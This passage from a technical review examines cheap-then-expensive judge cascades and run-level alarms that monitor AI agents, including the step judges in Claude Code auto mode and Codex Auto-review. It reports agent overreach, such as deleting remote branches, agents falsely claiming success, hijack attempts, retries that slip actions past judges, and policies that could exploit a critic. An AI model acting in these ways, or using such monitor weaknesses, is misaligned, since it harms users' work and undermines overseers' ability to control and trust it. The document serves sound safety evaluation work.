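The two studies agree more than their headline results suggest. In the tests by Li and colleagues, JEV and GPT-6 were both right or both wrong on all but 2 of the 2,332 cases in which JEV was most confident. The studies differ mainly in how much the fallback judge helps on the doubtful cases. On JudgeBench, GPT-6 corrected 60 of JEV's 75 errors, because reasoning can often establish which answer to a mathematics or coding problem is correct, whereas it can't settle how engaging a dialogue is. Agent steps probably include both kinds of case. An expensive judge can work out whether an edit breaks a function, but it may be no better than a cheap one at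 judging whether an exploratory search was worthwhile.

### Real experiments as the second judge

A developer can avoid shared errors by making the second stage a measurement instead of another model. *Verify Less, Evolve More* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to train agents that propose changes to machine-learning programs. To find out whether a change helps, the developer normally has to train and test the modified program. The researchers trained a critic model to predict the result from a description of the change.

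The critic assesses each idea 16 times. If at most three verdicts differ from the majority, the majority verdict becomes the training reward. Otherwise the system runs the real experiment. During training, it ran experiments for 36.3% of ideas, so 10,000 experiments were enough for about 110 policy updates instead of 40. On test tasks, a 9-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 25.2 on average, compared with 19.6 when training ran an experiment for every idea. A 35-billion-parameter model scored 24.6, compared with 19.3.

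The factor of 2.75 is 1/0.363, so it leaves out the cost of the critic's 16 assessments per idea. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't measure the saving in total computing power. The approach makes most sense where a real test costs far more than 16 model calls, as training a machine-learning model often does. For a coding agent whose tests run in seconds, running them every time would be simpler.

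On a benchmark of past ideas, the critic escalated about 30% of them, which caught about 70% of its errors. That is hard to reconcile with its accuracy. The larger critic classified 63% of changes correctly as better, equal or worse. If its majority verdicts were no more accurate than that, it would have been wrong on 37% of ideas, and the errors caught would equal about 26% of all ideas. The critic would then have been wrong on about 86% of the ideas it escalated. Voting may have made it considerably more accurate, but Bai and colleagues don't report by how much.

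The escalation rate was also higher in training than on the benchmark, probably because the policy's ideas differed from those in the critic's data. It is useful to escalate unfamiliar ideas more often, but the system never tests ideas on which the critic is confident. Without random spot checks, nobody would notice if the policy learned to exploit the critic's mistakes.

### What changes when the cases are steps

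In nearly all of these tests, the cascades judge single answers or ideas. Li and colleagues note that they didn't test JEV inside an agent, where an error affects later steps. SWE-Verifier's gate and the two-stage classifier in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, work on individual agent actions, but there is much less evidence for such cascades.

The cost formula is less favourable to cascades because c₂, the cost of a verdict from the expensive judge, rises as escalations become rarer. Checks at fixed intervals save less than expected for the same reason. In the 200-step example with Claude Fable 5.2, a verdict costs five cents when Fable judges every step and about 14 cents when a cascade escalates every tenth step. If the cache expires between escalations, each verdict costs about 88 cents, and the cascade costs more in total than having Fable judge every step.

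Calibration is also harder because the guarantee in *Trust or Escalate* requires independent cases, and 500 steps from ten runs aren't independent. If the agent misunderstands the task in one run, the judge may make the same mistake on all 50 steps of that run. The developer should therefore treat the run as the unit of calibration and collect many runs, even if each supplies only a few labelled steps.

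### One threshold for a whole run

Even a low false positive rate per step adds up over a long run. If each good step has a probability f of triggering an alarm and the steps are independent, a run of n good steps triggers at least one with probability

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a judge wrongly flags 1% of steps and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 39% in a 50-step run and 87% in a 200-step run. To keep false alarms to 10% of 200-step runs, the rate per step would have to be about 0.05%. Real scores within a run are correlated, which usually makes the chance of a false alarm lower, but a developer can't calculate it from the rate per step alone.

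*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) solves this by calibrating the threshold on the highest suspicion score in each run. The developer records this maximum for a set of successful runs and sets the threshold so that only the allowed share of new successful runs should ever exceed it. This works for runs of any length, and steps within a run can depend on each other, as long as the runs themselves are independent and similar to future ones. To limit false alarms to 10% of successful runs with 95% certainty, the developer needs at least 29 successful runs. With exactly 29, the threshold is the highest score in any of them. A 5% limit requires at least 59 runs, and a 1% limit requires at least 299.

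Their method also combines the scores so far instead of using only the latest. It estimates how much more likely the sequence of scores would be in a failing run than in a successful one:

M_t = p(scores up to step t | failure) / p(scores up to step t | success)

A series of mildly suspicious steps can therefore raise an alarm even if no single step would. On one dataset, stopping runs at the alarm kept up to 90% of the agent's original accuracy while using 80% of the tokens.

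Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, applied calibration over whole runs to a computer-use agent that completed 290 of 361 OSWorld tasks. An alarm is especially useful for this agent because 64 of its 71 failed runs ended with a claim of success. The cheap stage isn't a language model. It combines six signals, including the number of output tokens, phrases such as "going in circles", and how much the screen changes, into a score S_t for each step. It then adds up the evidence:

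W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + S_t − 0.5)

Ordinary steps bring the total back towards zero, and a long unproductive stretch raises it to the alarm threshold. The researchers set this threshold based on the share of successful runs that ever reach it.

| Allowed share of false alarms | Successful runs with an alarm | Failed runs with an alarm | Median steps left at the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 28.2% | 42 |
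| 10% | 6.6% | 42.3% | 31 |
| 20% | 15.9% | 60.6% | 19 |

The false-alarm rate exceeded the 10% limit in only 4.5% of 200 repetitions with separate test runs, so calibration over runs worked as intended. Kumar and colleagues didn't test a threshold set on single steps, so their results don't show how badly that alternative fails. The guarantee doesn't limit missed failures. The alarm detected none of the failures in media-player and document tasks, which tended to end quickly and without visible trouble.

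The researchers then used the alarm, with the 20% limit, to call Claude Opus 5 during a run. When they reran 70 failed tasks, the alarm triggered a call to Opus on 38, and 23 of the 70 succeeded. Having Opus plan all 70 tasks from the start also produced 23 successes. The researchers estimate that 13 of the successes in each test could have come from simply running the tasks again, because results vary between runs.

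The alarm also went off in 46 runs that had originally succeeded. When the researchers reran those tasks with Opus available, eight failed. The total therefore rose by 15 tasks, from 290 to 305. Successful runs were four times as common as failed ones, so more than half of the 84 tasks with an alarm were ones the agent had completed without help, even though the false alarm rate was only 16%.

How strict the alarm should be depends on what it triggers. If it only calls an expensive judge, a false alarm wastes one verdict, and a developer can tolerate several per run. If it stops the agent, a false alarm can end a task that would have succeeded. In another test, stopping the agent at a threshold tuned to about 10% false alarms saved 28% of output tokens but reduced the share of completed tasks from 80% to 72%.

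A threshold calibrated on one agent may not work well for another. When the researchers applied the alarm to runs with a stronger planning model, the share of false alarms tripled. Recalibrating requires new successful runs but no labelled failures, so it takes fairly little work for an agent that changes a few times a year. During reinforcement learning, the policy changes with every update, so a developer would have to repeat the calibration throughout training.

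## Step judging in deployed coding agents

Two widely used coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, already have a language model judge individual actions before they run. Both run commands on a developer's computer, where a wrong command can delete work or expose a password. Originally, users had to approve such commands, and they approved nearly all of them, some probably out of habit. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) put the approval rate at 93%, and by August the company's figure was 97%.

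In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a judge allows or blocks actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced it as the default on several subscription plans from August 14. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, newer versions of Claude Code start all interactive terminal sessions in auto mode. The system combines several of the savings described above: a gate of fixed rules, a shortened history, a cascade and caching.

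### Which actions reach the judge

Claude Code runs file reads and searches without judging them because they can't change anything. It also doesn't judge edits to files inside the project, which the user can review and undo with version control. The judge assesses most other actions, including shell commands, web requests, calls to external tools and file changes outside the project. In the 50-step bug fix, the judge would skip the searches, file reads and edits, and would mostly assess test runs.

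The judge still receives the unjudged edits as part of the history, so if the agent writes a script and later runs it, the judge can assess what the script does.

Users can add their own rules, which may exempt the most dangerous actions. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python, which can run almost anything. Auto mode suspends these broad rules but keeps narrow ones, such as one allowing a particular test command.

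Claude Code also reuses some verdicts. If the judge allows a connection to a server from inside a sandbox (a restricted environment), Claude Code skips the check for later connections to that server until new content enters the conversation.

### Two verdicts from one prompt

The judge first returns a single token, under instructions to lean towards blocking. If the judge allows the action, it runs. Otherwise, the same model receives the same prompt, except that the final instruction asks it to reason before answering. Because only the end of the prompt changes, nearly all of the second request comes from the cache.

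The cascades in the previous section escalated any verdict with low confidence. Auto mode escalates only verdicts to block, so the second stage can release an action but can't stop one that the first stage allowed. It can therefore reduce false alarms but never reduce misses. Anthropic measured both effects:

| Verdicts used | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreach missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
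|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The first column comes from 10,000 real actions in sessions run by Anthropic employees. The second comes from 52 real cases in which the agent went beyond what the user had authorised. In one such incident, an agent asked to clean up old branches tried to delete branches on the remote server. The third column comes from 1,000 generated attempts to send data somewhere it shouldn't go.

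Out of 1,000 harmless actions, the first stage clears about 915 with a one-token verdict and sends about 85 to the second stage, which blocks about 4. The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also lets through about 11% of the overreach that the first stage had caught.

The 17% miss rate is imprecise because it comes from only 52 cases, nine of which the judge missed. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it treated a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the change's history. Anthropic tried rewording the judge's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its side effects.

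The judge sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' outputs. The main purpose is to keep a persuasive agent or hostile text in a file from influencing the judge directly. Leaving these out also shortens the input, probably by a lot, because file contents and test logs can take up much of a coding trajectory. Adding the explanations and outputs made the judge less accurate on overreach, much as extra screenshots did in *SeekJudge*. Showing the judge only the tool calls reduced misses further, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

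The shortened history sometimes leaves out a fact the judge needs. For example, if the agent deletes a job by its identification number, the judge can't tell whether the number came from an earlier search or the agent made it up. Anthropic has since restored selected facts instead of the full outputs. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code now checks for unsaved work before running a command that would discard it and includes the result in the judge's input. After the safety company Apollo Research tested auto mode with artificial attacks, Anthropic's main change was to add more context of this kind, and the miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

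### False alarms over a long run

At a false positive rate of 0.4%, a run of 200 harmless judged actions would average 0.8 false alarms, compared with 17 if the first stage blocked actions on its own. If errors are independent, about 55% of such runs would have at least one false alarm, and these runs would fail unnecessarily if every block ended the session.

In auto mode, a block usually leads to one retry. The agent receives the refusal as a tool result, with an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If false alarms were independent, a harmless run would almost never reach either limit, since 20 false alarms would take about 5,000 judged actions.

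In practice, errors probably cluster among certain users. Anthropic notes that repeated blocks usually mean the judge lacks information about the user's systems. A developer whose company storage isn't on the list of trusted destinations might see the same false alarm several times in an afternoon, while other developers see none.

In ordinary use at the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions over roughly three months included a block. A 0.4% rate would produce that share with about 26 harmless judged actions per session. But Anthropic doesn't say how long Gusto's sessions were or how many of the blocks were correct, so the figure doesn't confirm the rate.

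Most blocks could still be mistaken if real overreach is rare. If overreach made up one in every 1,000 judged actions, only about 17% of blocks would be correct. That error rate is acceptable when a block prompts a retry, but a developer who used the same verdicts to penalize actions in training would mostly penalize good ones.

Retries also give an overeager agent more chances to get an action past the judge. If the judge missed each attempt independently 17% of the time, at least one of three attempts would get through 43% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because a judge that blocks an action will tend to block close variants of it.

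### A comparison with human approval

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic compared it with human approval. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers didn't know which behaviour the study was measuring, and the command never ran, even if they approved it.

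The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 that a tester had approved, and testers refused six that auto mode allowed. The testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's block rate stayed level.

The test probably overstates the difference for careful developers, because the testers worked in an artificial environment and had nothing of their own to lose. The commands were meant to be obviously dangerous, and auto mode still allowed 116 of them, so the 89% is weak evidence about subtle overreach.

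Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model judged that 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly requested. Users chose their own modes, so differences in their work could explain part of this gap.

Both comparisons measure auto mode against typical human approval. Anthropic said in March that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. It still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

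### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI released a similar system for Codex in April 2026. Codex normally works in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. Actions within those limits run without a verdict. When Codex asks to go beyond them, a second agent decides whether to allow the action.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate this with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI:

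| Result | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox, not reviewed | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Denied, then continued with a safer approach | 4 |
| Denied, then stopped to ask the user | 3 |

The sandbox removes the need for about 93% of verdicts, which also limits how often denials interrupt a run. If denials are independent, the chance of at least one is about 86% in 200 reviewed actions, but only 13% in 200 actions of any kind. An error rate per judged action can therefore mislead readers about how often an agent is interrupted, unless the developer also reports how many actions need a verdict. Anthropic says only that most actions in Claude Code don't reach the judge.

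At launch, Auto-review's judge was GPT-5.4 Thinking at low reasoning effort. It reasoned about every request, because Auto-review has no one-token stage. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the judge receives a compact transcript that includes relevant tool outputs and the agent's visible messages, but not its hidden reasoning. The judge can also look up missing information, though it rarely does. OpenAI gives its judge more evidence than Anthropic does, but this makes the input longer and exposes the judge to more misleading text.

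Auto-review approved 99.1% of the actions that users had approved. The other 0.9% aren't necessarily false alarms, because users sometimes approve things they shouldn't. It denied 90.3% of artificial cases of overreach. This figure can't be compared directly with the 83% for auto mode, which comes from 52 real cases.

An outside test commissioned by Anthropic ran the same 720 attempts to hijack the agent against Anthropic's auto mode and OpenAI's Auto-review. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But the agents differed much more than the judges did. Without any checks, 19.03% of attempts succeeded against Sol and an average of 0.09% against the Claude models. Auto-review therefore stopped about 70% of the attacks that would have worked, while auto mode had almost none to stop. Anthropic adds that OpenAI released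 a new version of Auto-review shortly before the results came out.

Both companies worry that developers will turn off a check that interrupts them too often. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python". For a separate tool that reviews whole code changes, OpenAI accepted lower recall in return for fewer false alarms. If too many routine actions need Auto-review, OpenAI advises users to widen the sandbox slightly or allow specific harmless commands. Either change reduces both interruptions and the cost of judging.

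### What the checks cost

Neither company has published the cost of judging an action. At launch, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* said the mode might slightly affect token use, cost and waiting time, but gave no figures. In August, Anthropic described the overhead as a small number of extra tokens per tool call and stopped charging subscribers on several plans for it. The independent guide *Claude Code Auto Mode* reports that the charge ended on September 19 for business and API customers too. OpenAI's *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan* likewise lists the checks as free for users who sign in with a ChatGPT account. These decisions suggest that the checks cost little compared with running the agent itself, but the companies could also be absorbing a substantial cost to encourage safer use.

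List prices allow a rough estimate of the judge's cost. The judge in auto mode is Claude Sonnet 5 by default, even if the agent runs on a more expensive model. Anthropic's changelog for Claude Code lists Sonnet 5 at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Suppose the judge's input averages 20,000 tokens, of which 19,000 come from the cache at a tenth of the input price, and the second stage generates 500 tokens of reasoning.

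| Cost of judging 1,000 harmless actions | Total |
|---|---|
| One-token verdicts only | $6.30 |
| Both stages, with 85 actions escalated | $7.07 |
| Reasoning about every action | $11.30 |

Under these assumptions, a verdict costs about 0.7 cents, and the two-stage design saves 37% compared with reasoning about every action. Caching saves more, since the first stage's input alone would cost $40 without it. The main benefit of the one-token stage may be speed. At 100 tokens per second, skipping the reasoning for 915 actions saves about 76 minutes of waiting. Knowing the length of the judge's input, the cache hit rate and the amount of reasoning in the second stage would most improve this estimate.

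The savings from fixed rules don't carry over to training with step rewards. Claude Code can allow reads and project edits without judging them because it only checks whether an action is dangerous or unauthorised. But in the bug fix, step values depend mostly on which files the agent opened and what it edited. MONA would need an approval score for those steps too, so a developer who used auto mode's rules to choose which steps to judge would leave most of the bug fix's steps without a reward.
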